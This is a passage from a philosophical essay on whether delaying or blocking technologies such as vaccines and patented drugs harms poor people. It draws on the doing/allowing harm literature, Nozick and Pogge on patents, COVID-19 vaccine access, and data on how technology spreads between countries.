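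- *Sustaining* is keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped, perhaps by refilling a pool where mosquitoes breed just as it is drying up.
- *Enabling* is removing a barrier that would have stopped it, such as the net over a child's bed.
- *Forbearing to prevent* is not taking a step that would have stopped it, such as sending the vaccine.

According to Foot, a person does harm by starting or sustaining a harmful sequence of events, and allows harm by enabling such a sequence or choosing not to prevent it. She thinks the distinction matters because interfering with people means starting a new sequence, and rights against interference are generally stronger than rights to help.

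Foot's distinction between doing and allowing harm does not match the one between action and inaction. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance without doing anything, while someone who takes down a bed net acts but, for Foot, only allows the infection. Quinn's distinction is closer to the one between action and inaction, since it depends on whether the agent's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or a failure to act. If a minister spends the day opening a bridge when he should be signing a vaccine order, and children die as a result, his contribution to their deaths is his failure to sign.

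Foot and Quinn therefore agree about an official who never sends a vaccine but disagree about the bed net. A similar disagreement arises over most cases of blocking and withdrawal.

### Bennett's attack and Woollard's defence

Jonathan Bennett accepts that there is a real difference between doing and allowing harm but thinks it is too trivial to matter morally. On his analysis, an agent did the harm if most of the ways they could have behaved at the time would have avoided it, and allowed it if most would have led to it anyway. Someone who pours salt on a slug does harm, because almost anything else they could have done would have spared it. Someone who fails to move a slug out of the path of a car allows harm, because it would still have died if they had done almost anything else. But the number of alternatives that would have led to the same result seems to have nothing to do with how badly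 anyone behaved.

Bennett thinks people commonly believe killing is worse than letting die because killings are usually easier to avoid. When the two are equally easy to avoid, he sees no moral difference. On his view, an official who could release a vaccine with one signature would have no more excuse for leaving the order unsigned than for signing a ban.

Bennett's test gives the wrong answer in some cases. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an assassin called Sassan, who shoots Victor while a second assassin waits to do it if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died almost whatever Sassan did, so Bennett's test implies that Sassan merely allowed the death. Woollard's survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* traces the mistake to the assumption that people who do harm must make a difference to whether it happens. Likewise, a minister who bans a vaccine while another ministry stands ready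 to ban it may make no child worse off overall, but he is still the one who kept the vaccine out.

We still have to answer Bennett's main challenge and explain why the difference should matter. Quinn argues that if other people could kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong to the community rather than to you. Howard-Snyder replies that this argument does not favour rights against harm in particular. She thinks it equally supports an arbitrary rule that ranks rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half, since that rule would also give people some say over their bodies.

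Fiona Woollard tries to fill this gap with the idea of *imposition*, which happens when one person's needs or behaviour intrude on what belongs to another. If I injure you, my behaviour intrudes on your body. If I had to hand over whatever you needed, your needs would intrude on my body and belongings. Woollard argues that nothing would really be ours without protection against both kinds of imposition, so we need both a rule against doing harm and permission to allow it.

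This seems to me a better answer than Quinn's because it explains why rights against harm and permission not to help belong together. It applies easily to some pauses, protecting a farmer whose crop an official wants to pull up and giving the owner of a vaccine some freedom over its use. But the defence works only once we know what belongs to whom, which is hard to settle for a patented drug.

### Removing and blocking protection

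Blocking and withdrawal both leave people without a protection they would otherwise have had. Jeff McMahan offers two simpler cases. In *Impoverished Village*, you have given your accountant full power over your money, and you learn that because of a misunderstanding he is about to sign away 10% of your income to save people in a remote village. You phone and tell him not to. In *Burning Building*, a person leaps from a burning building, and a firefighter quickly sets up a self-standing net below before leaving for other work. The jumper's enemy then removes the net. Both actions remove something that would have saved a life, but the phone call looks like letting people die, while removing the net looks like killing.

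McMahan explains the contrast by arguing that someone who removes a protection merely allows harm if he provided it himself and it either needs more from him or is not yet operating. Otherwise he does harm. You donated your own money and it had not yet reached the village, so you merely allow the deaths. The enemy did not provide the net, so he kills. If the firefighter moves the net before the jumper lands, to catch two people leaping from another building, he lets the jumper die.

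Technologies differ on these factors. HIV drugs must be supplied continually, so on McMahan's account a donor who stops paying for them allows the deaths that follow. A village well more or less sustains itself, so a charity that dug one and later filled it in would do harm, even though it provided the well. McMahan's factors concern removing protection, but they extend naturally to preventing it from arriving. A customs officer who turns back another country's vaccines does harm, because he provided none of them.

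A donor who withdraws HIV drugs can leave a patient far worse off without having killed her. That verdict may sound too lenient, since withdrawal seemed the clearest harm of the five kinds of pause. But Quinn describes a man who usually lights his elderly neighbour's furnace and one day rushes off to save some friends instead. If the neighbour freezes to death, the man has let him die rather than killed him, though the neighbour may still have had a right to the help.

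Samuel Rickless thinks that people who remove barriers to an existing threat always allow harm, and that the enemy's malice misleads us about the net. Woollard's survey tests this with a case in which a private citizen moves a net to save his wife, who is trapped in another burning building. He seems to let the jumper die if the net is his own, but to kill the jumper if the net is the jumper's. Malice cannot explain this difference, because the citizen's motive is the same in both versions.

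Rickless's view also has to account for shootings, because the trigger in many guns works by removing a barrier, as Jonathan Schaffer has argued. Rickless could reply, as he does about a hangman who opens a trapdoor, that nothing threatened the victim beforehand. That reply would not make blocking a vaccine count as killing, since malaria already threatened the child.

Quinn and Bennett take the opposite view, that removing a barrier is always doing harm. On this view, the phone call to the accountant is a killing, which is hard to believe. The classification also depends on how aid is renewed. A minister who cancels an aid grant that renews automatically each year does harm, while one who lets a grant lapse by not renewing it merely allows harm, though the patients lose the same drugs. Bennett can accept this because he thinks the label has no moral weight. It is harder for Quinn to accept,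 and although he suggested that withdrawals of aid might need special treatment, he never explained what it would be.

Other philosophers put these cases in a third category. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. He thinks it is morally equivalent to allowing harm, unless the resources the victim needs belong to someone other than the agent, in which case it is worse. Timothy Hall calls it denying resources and thinks its moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resources.

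Barry and Øverland, in *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, call this category enabling harm and, unlike Foot, do not treat it as a kind of allowing. They ask whether the agent is relevant to the harm through something he did, and whether a complete causal process links that action to the harm. A rich country that pollutes the ocean and poisons a poor country's fish meets both tests, so it does harm. A rich country that ignores people in need meets neither, so it allows harm. A rich country that puts a tariff on a poor country's food exports meets only the first test and so enables harm, because it acts, but its action stops trade that would have prevented deaths. Blocking a vaccine has the same structure.

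Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, replies that it matters whose barrier the agent removes. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who cannot move, and a parked car will stop it. If Bob drives the car away, she thinks he does harm if the car is Victor's and allows harm if the car is Bob's. No difference in energy or momentum explains this. She therefore thinks that to judge trade policy, we must ask who has a claim to the barrier, separately from who needs it. Hanser and Hall disagree with her about how many categories there are, but they also think the moral answer depends on whose resources are at stake.

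### How the five kinds of pause compare

The table applies these views to one example of each kind of pause. In every example, people die of a disease that the technology would have prevented or treated.

| Pause | Foot, as usually read, and Rickless | Quinn and Bennett | McMahan | Woollard | Barry and Øverland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgoing: a laboratory does not develop a vaccine | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing |
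| Withholding: a firm does not share its drug | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing |
| Blocking: a government turns back a charity's vaccines | Allowing | Doing | Doing | Doing, if the patients already have a claim to the vaccines | Enabling |
| Withdrawal: a donor cancels the HIV drugs it pays for | Allowing | Doing | Allowing | Allowing | Enabling |
| Reversal: a government seizes villagers' own water pumps | Allowing | Doing | Doing | Doing | Enabling |

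All the views agree that forgoing and withholding count as allowing harm, but only where people hold back their own work or goods. A government that forbids scientists to continue their research is blocking them, even if everyone calls the policy a moratorium. People who hold back only what is theirs may still be to blame, since someone can be responsible for a death that he only allowed.

The views disagree about cases where the agent has to act. They disagree differently about withdrawing help than about blocking a technology, because a donor who withdraws is taking back its own continuing help. For reversal, it also matters what the technology was doing. A government that bans leaded petrol takes something from drivers, but it also stops them from poisoning other people, and that poisoning is a clear case of doing harm.

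The official in the opening example is hard to classify because the example does not say who would have supplied the vaccine. If his own government would have supplied it, he withheld it and allowed the deaths. If a charity offered it and he refused to let it in, he blocked it, and Quinn, McMahan, and Barry and Øverland would all expect a stronger justification from him.

### Experiments on these judgements

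Philosophers who defend these classifications rely heavily on intuitions about cases, and some researchers have tested whether other people share them. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, ran three experiments, each with 240 people in the United States whom they recruited online. Each participant read one short story in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures a man called Tom. The stories differed in what another man, John, did:

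- In *Push*, he pushes the cart.
- In *Interpose*, he puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the way.
- In *Remove*, he takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart.
- In *Stayback*, he does not put a rock in the cart's path.

Each story had two versions. In one, John knew Tom would be hurt and could easily have avoided it. In the other, he did not know and nobody could have expected him to. About 30 people read each version in each experiment. The first figure in each cell of the table below is for the version in which John knew.

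| Story | Chose "doing harm" over "allowing harm" | Chose "enabling harm" from three options | Agreed that John should compensate Tom (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 83% / 57% | 13% / 53% | 6.2 / 4.9 |
| Interpose | 60% / 40% | 53% / 77% | 6.0 / 2.6 |
| Remove | 63% / 20% | 37% / 63% | 5.9 / 2.5 |
| Stayback | 10% / 7% | 20% / 17% | 4.3 / 2.6 |

The Interpose case resembles blocking a technology, and the Remove case resembles withdrawing one. People divided over both cases when they had only two options. When they had three, the most common answer for each was enabling, though by only one response when John knowingly removed the rock. The answers about compensation are more useful for judging a pause. People thought John owed about as much for knowingly blocking Tom's escape as for knowingly pushing the cart, but no more than a bystander if he didn't know. If people judge governments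 in the same way, they will do little to excuse a government that blocks a vaccine after doctors have warned it about the deaths, even if it only enabled them.

The results support a third category less firmly than Barry and colleagues suggest. More than half of participants said John enabled harm when he unknowingly pushed the cart, although a complete causal process ran from his push to Tom's injury. Some may have used "enabling" to mean something like "less to blame". The rocks also had no owner in any of the stories, so the experiments cannot test Woollard's claim that ownership matters.

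An older experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky raises a broader doubt. They asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. In one group, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain rather than take a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. A second group was offered the same two options, described by how many people would die instead of how many would be saved. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, which was now worded as 400 people dying.

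Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people mind a loss more than a missed gain, and that the description of an outcome affects whether they see it as a loss or a missed gain. Some philosophers suspect that the distinction between doing and allowing harm reflects only these tendencies. If so, people might judge a vaccine delay more harshly when a newspaper reports 40,000 deaths than when it reports 40,000 lives not yet saved.

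Kamm replies with a case in which everyone faces a loss. You are driving five healthy people to get anti-venom before poisonous snakes reach the town, and you will arrive in time only if you run over a healthy person blocking the road. Running that person over still seems wrong, and dislike of losses cannot explain why. Kamm adds that the right baseline is usually what would happen if the agent did not intervene, however anyone describes it. Camilla Colombo objects that this choice of baseline already assumes a particular account of doing and allowing. She thinks our intuitions are reliable in standard cases but less so in unusual or underdescribed ones. Many pauses are both unusual and underdescribed, so there is reason to find out who supplied the technology and what the agent did before trusting a first reaction.

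### The paralysis argument

Unforeseeable effects create a different problem for the doctrine. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) starts with the example of a drive to the supermarket. The trip slightly delays other drivers, which can change when a couple conceives and therefore which child they have. That person will help some people and harm others, perhaps in a car accident, and will affect further births. Over centuries, one trip may cause and prevent a great many deaths.

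They compare this to shaking a box that holds a pair of enchanted dice. You gain $1 for shaking it, but a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone. People who accept the usual constraints on doing harm should refuse to shake the box, because saving one person does not make up for killing another. By the same reasoning, these people should also refuse to drive to the supermarket.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose you expect a trip to cause *n* unforeseen deaths and save *n* lives, and that if you stay at home you will allow the same numbers of deaths and rescues. Count each life saved as 1, each death you allow as −1 and each death you cause as −*k*, where *k* is greater than 1 because doing harm is worse than allowing it. Staying at home scores *n* − *n* = 0, while going out scores *n* − *kn*, which is lower by (*k* − 1)*n*. If *n* is large, no ordinary benefit of the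 trip can make up the difference, so you should do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and offer it as a reason to doubt the usual constraints. It doesn't support pausing technology, because a ban is also an action with unforeseeable effects. They think the most promising way out is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, since the expected benefits might be large enough to outweigh the unforeseen harms.

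Charlotte Unruh gives a less drastic answer in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023). On her view, the extra reason against doing harm applies only when an action raises someone's risk of harm, judged in advance. The hidden effects of a trip to the supermarket are as likely to help any given person as to hurt them, so they raise nobody's risk. Delaying a vaccine, however, foreseeably raises the risk to the children who would have received it.

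MacAskill and Mogensen had already answered a similar reply with a case from Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. The ambulance could reduce everyone's risk of death, but MacAskill and Mogensen think the town is not permitted to use it. If they are right, an action can breach the constraint without raising anyone's risk. Unruh's answer still seems more plausible than paralysis, because the town knows that its ambulance is designed to run people over in certain conditions, while a shopper has no idea how a trip might hurt anyone.

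### The cost of not delaying others

The distinction matters because it affects how much someone must sacrifice to avoid causing a delay. Barry and Øverland compare three cases in which a runaway cart will crush one of your limbs unless you stop it with a rock. You may use the rock even if you could have saved a stranger's life with it. You may not use it if putting it in place would crush an innocent person. If the rock is already shielding a stranger who will die without it, they think taking it is clearly wrong too, though perhaps less so. Woollard does not think this last verdict is clear.

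A government might have to sacrifice money, an industry or its own citizens' health to supply a technology or avoid blocking it. If Rachels or Bennett is right, it must sacrifice as much to supply a vaccine as to avoid banning one, other things being equal. Morality could then be far more demanding than most people think, or far more permissive about bans. Rickless would require much less of a government that blocks a vaccine without malice. It would need to sacrifice no more to avoid blocking the vaccine than to provide help. Quinn would require a great deal of anyone who blocks a technology or cancels support for it. McMahan would require a great deal of a government that blocks it, but not of a donor that stops its own continuing aid.

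Woollard's answer depends on ownership. If a snake bites Bob and he must drive to hospital at once, she thinks he may take his own car even though Victor is sheltering behind it, but he may not take Victor's. Similarly, a country with its own outbreak could keep doses it had planned to donate, but could not seize doses a poorer country had already bought.

Barry and Øverland would require a government to sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. They are also more willing to let a government enable some deaths than kill people to prevent a larger number of deaths. In their example, a trade subsidy ends 10,000 poverty-related deaths in one country and raises the toll in another from 1,000 to 2,000. They think the subsidy is probably permissible, although killing 1,000 people to save 10,000 would not be. Someone could use the same reasoning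 to defend blocking a technology to prevent a greater danger, but would need good evidence that the danger is real and that the block would reduce it.

MacAskill and Mogensen's way of avoiding paralysis is the most demanding, because it leaves almost no room for projects that do not serve the distant future. Unruh's answer avoids this by limiting the constraint against doing harm to actions that, judged in advance, raise someone's risk. That limit does not excuse a minister who bans a vaccine, because he knows which region's children will be at greater risk.

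## Deciding whether poor people have a claim to the technology

Hanser, Hall and Woollard hold that keeping people from something they need is more serious if the thing doesn't belong to whoever withholds it. To apply this to a delayed technology, we have to know who is entitled to the technology.

In *The Health Impact Fund and Its Justification by Appeal to Human Rights*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge (2009) contrasts two laws that leave poor people to die. One gives the president's son all the water that nobody yet owns, and he sells it at prices only the rich can afford. The other recognises people who plant and harvest food as its owners, so anyone without food or money starves. Pogge thinks libertarians would reject the first law but could accept the second, because the farmers had a claim to their food before any law recognised it and the son had no such claim to the water. Much of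 the dispute about technology is over whether the inventor of a new medicine has a claim to it like the farmers' claim to their food.

### Nozick's medical researcher

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, treats a new medicine like the food. He starts from a condition adapted from John Locke, that people may make an unowned thing their own only if those who can no longer use it are no worse off or are compensated. So nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The owner of a water hole also may not charge whatever he likes if all the others dry up, even though he did nothing wrong.

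Suppose a medical researcher makes an effective drug from common chemicals and will sell it only on his own terms. Nozick thinks this does not breach the condition. The chemicals are still plentiful, so the researcher has deprived nobody of anything. Similarly, a surgeon who is the only one able to perform some operation takes nothing from her patients by eating ordinary food to keep up her strength. By this reasoning, a company that invents a malaria vaccine could withhold it for five or even fifty years.

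However, Nozick recognizes that someone else might have made the same discovery. Suppose the researcher finds the drug in 2027 and another laboratory would have found it in 2035. Until 2035, patients who go without the drug are no worse off than if he had never lived. After that, they are worse off if his patent still keeps the other laboratory out of the market. Nozick concludes that independent inventors should be free to use and sell what they invent. But people rarely try to invent what already exists, so he also suggests limiting patents to roughly the time that independent discovery would have taken, which is eight years in this example. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement on intellectual property requires twenty years for drugs and vaccines.

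The same reasoning may apply more widely than Nozick intended. C4SIF's *nozick on intellectual property* (2026), published by a campaign against patents, quotes a paper in which Lehto argues that it could also justify time limits on physical property. It could apply to land, for example, because somebody else would eventually have found the land.

Nozick's researcher also seems to fund his own work, which many real inventors do not. Majalla's *The Folly of Hoarding Knowledge in the COVID-19 Age*, an essay from early 2021, notes that taxpayers and non-profit organisations paid a large share of the cost of most leading COVID-19 vaccines, and that drug companies joined after others had taken most of the risk. Public money weakens a company's claim to exclude people, but mainly in favour of those whose taxes paid for the work, who seldom lived in poor countries. A patient in Malawi gains a claim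 from it only if the government that provides the money demands wide access in return.

Copying is a bigger problem for the argument. The researcher can keep his recipe secret, but rival firms can cheaply work out how to make many real medicines. To stop them, an inventor needs the government to forbid others to make the drug from their own chemicals. Pogge imagines a woman who builds the first wheelbarrow from her own wood and then claims to own the *type*, so that nobody may build another without her permission. Her neighbours had been free to make what they liked from their own wood and never agreed to give up that freedom. Pogge concludes that libertarians should condemn patents rather than defend them.

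Nozick could reply that fencing off unowned land also takes away a freedom without asking, and that this is permissible if nobody ends up worse off. But the neighbours already own the wood. The reply also depends on a change of baseline. Lambrecht (2015), in *On water drinkers and magical springs*, a paper about copyright, points out that Nozick compares people's position with one in which nobody owns the resource when he discusses land, but with one in which the invention does not exist when he discusses intellectual property. By the baseline he uses for land, a patent would leave many patients far worse off than if the drug existed and nobody owned it.

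The example therefore supports a right to withhold a drug or a secret, but not a right to have the state block other people from making the drug.

### Patents and the price of medicines

Besides the appeal to natural rights, the usual defence of patents, as Singer and Schroeder explain, is that they do more good than harm, chiefly by encouraging new medicines. Pogge accepts much of this. If competitors could copy a drug at once, its inventor could not recover the cost of research, and companies would do far less of it. Poor people who fall ill after the patent expires may then benefit from a drug that would otherwise have come much later, though the burden falls on those who fall ill before it expires.

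Patents can keep many people from getting a drug they need. Pogge (2023), in *Pharmaceutical Patents and Economic Inequality*, gives the example of sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug that Gilead introduced in the United States in 2013 at $84,000 a course, roughly 3,000 times what it cost to make. Five years later, only about 7% of the 71 million people with the disease had received treatment. Before the TRIPS agreement, Indian firms could often find another way of making a patented drug and sell it legally at home and in countries with similar laws. Governments can still override a patent by issuing a *compulsory licence*, which lets another firm make the drug. Malaysia did so for sofosbuvir, but many governments fear retaliation from richer ones. Gilead allowed cheap copies in some poorer countries, though not in Brazil, China or most other middle-income countries.

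Many poor patients cannot get even cheap, unpatented drugs, so patents are not the only barrier. Drug companies sometimes argue that high prices therefore do little harm. Pogge replies that if either of two barriers is enough to keep a patient from a medicine, this argument would excuse those responsible for both. His reply also works against anyone who defends a ban by pointing to broken refrigerators, but it doesn't change how many deaths lifting the ban alone would prevent.

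Whether patents wrong these patients depends partly on whether governments could fund the research another way. Pogge and the economist Aidan Hollis propose a Health Impact Fund, which would reward companies according to how much their new medicines improve health, provided they sold them at cost. If countries that together earn a third of the world's income each gave 0.03% of their own income, the fund would have received about $6 billion a year at 2009 income levels. Pogge argues that once such an alternative is available, a government can no longer say that it has to let some poor people die now to save others later. But the fund was still a proposal in 2023, and the strength of his argument depends on the evidence that the fund would work.

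### Pogge's case against the global order

According to Pogge, rich countries and the rulers of poor ones harm the poor through three mechanisms, one of which is drug patents. Dimitriu (2013) describes all three in *Dañar a los pobres*.

- *Resource and borrowing privileges.* Other states allow whoever controls a country to sell its natural resources and borrow in its name. Pogge compares this to a gang that seizes a warehouse. Someone who buys the stolen goods never legally owns them, but someone who buys a dictator's oil does, and courts around the world will protect the purchase. Citizens may also have to repay what a dictator borrowed, as happened in Argentina after military rule.
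- *Protectionist trade rules.* Rich countries use tariffs, quotas and subsidies to protect their own producers. Dimitriu gives the example of farmers in southern Mexico who went bankrupt when subsidised American crops lowered the price of their own.
- *Drug patents.* Poor countries have to enforce them to gain access to richer markets.

Pogge needs an unusual baseline to count all this as harm. In *Baselines for Determining Harm*, he compares how the poor fare with how they would fare under just rules, rather than with their own past or with what would otherwise have happened. Just rules, at a minimum, fulfil human rights as far as is reasonably possible. On his account, people harm those whose rights go unfulfilled if they impose a global order that foreseeably falls short of this standard when a feasible alternative would not. A rich country could therefore harm a poor one by delaying a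 technology even if existing trade rules would have kept it out anyway, because those rules may be unjust too.

Daskal's *Confining Pogge's Analysis of Global Poverty to Genuinely Negative Duties* (2013) explains why Pogge rejects a comparison with the past. Black Americans were better off under the segregation laws that followed the Civil War than under slavery, but those laws still harmed them.

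### Risse's reply

In *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, the philosopher Mathias Risse credits the same global order with enormous gains. In 1820, three quarters of the world's people lived on less than a dollar a day, adjusted for prices; by about 2000, slightly over a fifth did. Life expectancy in developing countries rose from 44 years in 1950 to 64 in 1999. Risse attributes these gains largely to industrialisation, technology from the countries that shaped the order and, more recently, international organisations whose absence would hurt the weakest countries most.

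He also doubts that any comparison would work except one with the past, which favours the existing order. Nobody can know how Africa would have fared without European conquest, because that depends on what people who were never born would have chosen. Comparing the present with a fair distribution of resources can show that something is wrong, but not who is to blame.

Pogge replies with an analogy to slavery in the United States in 1845. Even if slaves were then a shrinking share of the population, ate better than before and were whipped less often, these improvements would not give anyone a right to keep slaves. Similarly, growth in average incomes does not remove the claims of people who are still extremely poor. If anything, it shows that their poverty has become easier to end.

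The example shows that progress cannot excuse an injustice, but it does not show that the rules cause the poverty that remains. The effects of changing the rules on lending or trade are much harder to predict than the obvious effects of freeing a slave. Risse suspects that refusing to recognise dictators' sales and loans would make little difference, since people seized power for its own sake long before they could borrow abroad. But even if the order as a whole deserves credit for progress, some of its rules may not. Risse himself expected TRIPS to shift money, on balance, towards developed countries.

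Judging a pause does not require judging the last two centuries of history. Risse accepts that researchers can compare similar countries inside and outside an institution, or one country before and after it joined. They can study a ban or a patent rule in the same way.

### A narrower account of contribution

Barry and Øverland object that Pogge counts too much as contributing to harm. Suppose that in a poor country, 10,000 people a year would die of poverty without trade with a rich country, 6,000 would die under free trade, and 2,000 would die under trade rules that favoured the poor country. The two governments agree on free trade, which saves 4,000 lives a year. But on Pogge's view the rich country now contributes to 4,000 deaths a year, because the most generous rules would have prevented them, whereas it would have contributed to none if it had not traded. So if contributing in this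 sense were as bad as killing, the rich country should have refused to trade.

Barry and Øverland deny that choosing free trade amounts to killing, but they allow that the rich country may still be obliged to choose the most generous rules. Daskal finds a similar problem in Pogge's wording, which does not clearly separate taking part in institutions that generate poverty, which breaches a negative duty, from taking part in institutions that fail to prevent it, which does not.

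This narrower account treats Pogge's three mechanisms differently. Enforcing a drug patent appears to enable harm, as a tariff does. Failing to set up the Health Impact Fund merely allows harm. Buying resources from a violent regime could be the worst of the three, because Barry and Øverland think we must accept a heavy loss, perhaps even of a limb, rather than knowingly give someone money that will enable him to kill or terrorise others.

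A government that delays a technology is therefore responsible for what it blocked and, separately, for the help it could have given but didn't. It cannot be accused of killing everyone whom a perfect policy would have saved.

### COVID-19 vaccines

Early in 2021, according to Majalla, a few rich countries with 14% of the world's population had secured half of the planned 2021 supply of the leading COVID-19 vaccines. Of the 29 poorest countries, only Guinea had begun vaccinating people, and it had vaccinated 55. Critics accused rich countries of hoarding, but they used the word for several different acts.

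*Hoarding* in the strict sense is buying more doses than a country needs while others have none. Nozick says someone may buy a researcher's whole supply of a drug, but he assumes the ingredients remain plentiful, so others can still make their own. If factories and raw materials are scarce, a large order uses up what could have supplied someone else. The buyer then looks more like the owner of the only water hole, even if the contract was legal.

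*Refusing to license* means keeping other manufacturers from making the vaccine. Johnson & Johnson had an agreement with a South African firm, and AstraZeneca and Novavax had agreements with an Indian one, but most Western companies had no such agreements. About 40 other manufacturers in developing countries were already producing some 3.5 billion doses of various vaccines a year. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to waive its rules on intellectual property until the pandemic ended. Around 100 countries supported the waiver, but the United States, Britain and the European Union opposed it. In June 2022 members agreed only to make compulsory licences for COVID-19 vaccines easier to use. A full waiver would have stopped governments from blocking copies, but it could not have forced companies to teach others how to make their vaccines.

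*Failing to donate* means keeping spare doses that one already owns. This is withholding, and the people who needed the doses did not own them, so their case must rest on a duty to help.

Opponents of the waiver argued that poor countries might lack the skills and materials to make the vaccines. Majalla's essay cites the counterexample of Shantha Biotechnics, an Indian company that was refused vaccine technology by a Western firm in the 1980s on the grounds that its scientists would not understand it. Shantha then developed its own hepatitis B vaccine, which became available for $1 a dose. But the opponents' argument is awkward for rich countries even if it is right. If a shortage of materials meant that a waiver would have saved few lives, it also meant that every surplus dose a rich country bought came out of a limited supply. The hoarding mattered less if usable factories were standing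 idle, but in that case the refusal to license mattered more.

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that about 600,000 more deaths would have been averted if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of its people by the end of 2021. They fitted a model of the disease to deaths in 185 countries and territories, then reran it with more doses for the countries that had missed the target, assuming that people and governments would otherwise have behaved as they did. They did not take these doses from other countries, so the estimate leaves out any deaths that sharing might have caused in rich countries. They also did not separate shortages of vaccine from weak clinics or people's reluctance to be vaccinated, so the estimate covers the whole shortfall in vaccination, and only an unknown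 part of the 600,000 deaths resulted from hoarding or patents.

### What the law promises

The United Nations General Assembly's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development says that every person and all peoples have a human right to take part in and enjoy development, and that states have a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to it. But an Assembly declaration does not bind states as a treaty does, so a government that blocks a useful technology may go against the Declaration without breaking any obligation that a court could enforce. Because the Declaration also gives states the right to set their own development policies, both Burkina Faso's government, which ended the mosquito project, and villagers who wanted the project could cite it.

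The right to share in scientific progress has a firmer legal basis. It appears in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) and in Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966). States that have ratified the covenant must take steps towards fulfilling the right over time, using as much of their available resources as they can. The United States has not ratified it. A state that deliberately keeps a safe and affordable medicine from its own people would struggle to reconcile this with the covenant. The covenant is much vaguer about what a rich state owes to patients abroad.

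Article 15 also protects authors' interests in their scientific work, so both sides of a patent dispute can appeal to it. The committee that monitors the treaty distinguishes this protection from ordinary intellectual property rights, which companies can buy and sell, but its interpretations are not binding. TRIPS has stronger enforcement than the right to science. A government that breaks TRIPS may face a formal dispute and trade sanctions, while a patient who cannot afford a patented drug usually has no comparable remedy against the foreign government that insisted on the patent.

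### Singer's duty of rescue

Peter Singer argues in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. If you walk past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning, you should wade in, even though you will ruin your clothes. You have this duty although you did not push the child in and the child has no property right in your help. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference if the child is far away or if other people could help too. His argument therefore applies to poor people whether or not they own anything or anyone has harmed them.

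On this principle, an official who delays a vaccine to save a little money or avoid embarrassment acts wrongly, whether he blocks it or withholds it. Nozick's researcher also acts wrongly if he could share his drug with little sacrifice but doesn't, and so does a country that lets spare doses expire.

Libertarians such as Narveson deny that there is a duty to help. Others accept the duty but think it much weaker than the duty not to harm. According to Daskal, Pogge thinks that declining to spend $80 to save a child in Mali is not as wrong as killing the child to gain $80. The philosopher Joshua Cohen is impatient with such comparisons. He calls it a "theological distraction from a moral disgrace" to worry about whether we contributed to people's severe suffering when we could easily help them.

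A more common objection is that Singer asks too much, since there is always another child to save and the duty could take most of what a rich person or country has. This objection has some force against a demand that rich countries pay for every vaccine the poor need, but much less against a demand that they stop obstructing one, because lifting a ban or permitting a cheap copy often requires little sacrifice. Many delays of that kind would be wrong even under a weak duty of rescue.

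Singer's principle allows delaying a technology to protect something of comparable importance. For example, a health ministry could put a tuberculosis programme ahead of a malaria vaccine, but it would need to know roughly how many children each would save.

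## Testing the claim that development makes poor people's lives better

When a health ministry compares a vaccine with a tuberculosis programme, it can at least count the lives each would save. Most technologies are harder to judge because they are supposed to help poor people through a chain of effects. Technology supposedly lets people produce more and stay healthier. Producing more raises their incomes, and better health and higher incomes help them survive. The argument is also that longer and richer lives are better, and that the people who had least gain most.

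A pause harms the poor less if any of these links is weak. Lights defends the chain with the example of farming, where mechanised ploughs, irrigation and chemical fertilisers made food cheaper and famine rarer. The Green Revolution is a better-measured example. Gollin and colleagues estimated that delaying it by ten years would have reduced income by 17%. But both examples are famous successes, and we need to know how much technology usually helps poor countries.

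### How late technology arrives and how little people use it

Records rarely show when a technology first reached a country, so Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, inferred the dates from how its use grew. In their model, the first versions of a technology raise productivity a lot and later versions add less, so use grows quickly and then settles towards a steadier trend. The shape of this growth curve therefore shows how long a country has had the technology.

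*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) applied this method to 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average lag of 45 years between invention and adoption. An earlier version of the paper gave an average of 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Lags varied more between technologies than between countries. Japan, and later the fast-growing economies of East Asia, shortened their lags at about the same time as their incomes began to rise rapidly.

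Comin and Hobijn calculated that differences in when countries adopted technologies account for at least a quarter of the differences in their income per person. That is a large share for one factor, but late adoption may not cause all of it. Their model assumes that a country's income has no long-run effect on how soon it adopts a technology, because a bigger market raises the costs of adoption as much as the benefits. If poverty does delay adoption, that explains part of the relationship.

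New technologies also reach poorer countries much sooner than they used to. According to Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018), spindles, which date from 1779, took an average of 130 years to reach poorer countries. Fink and colleagues found that the lag averaged 50 years before 1950 and 15 years after 2000. A five-year ban would therefore add a third to the average lag now, compared with a tenth before 1950.

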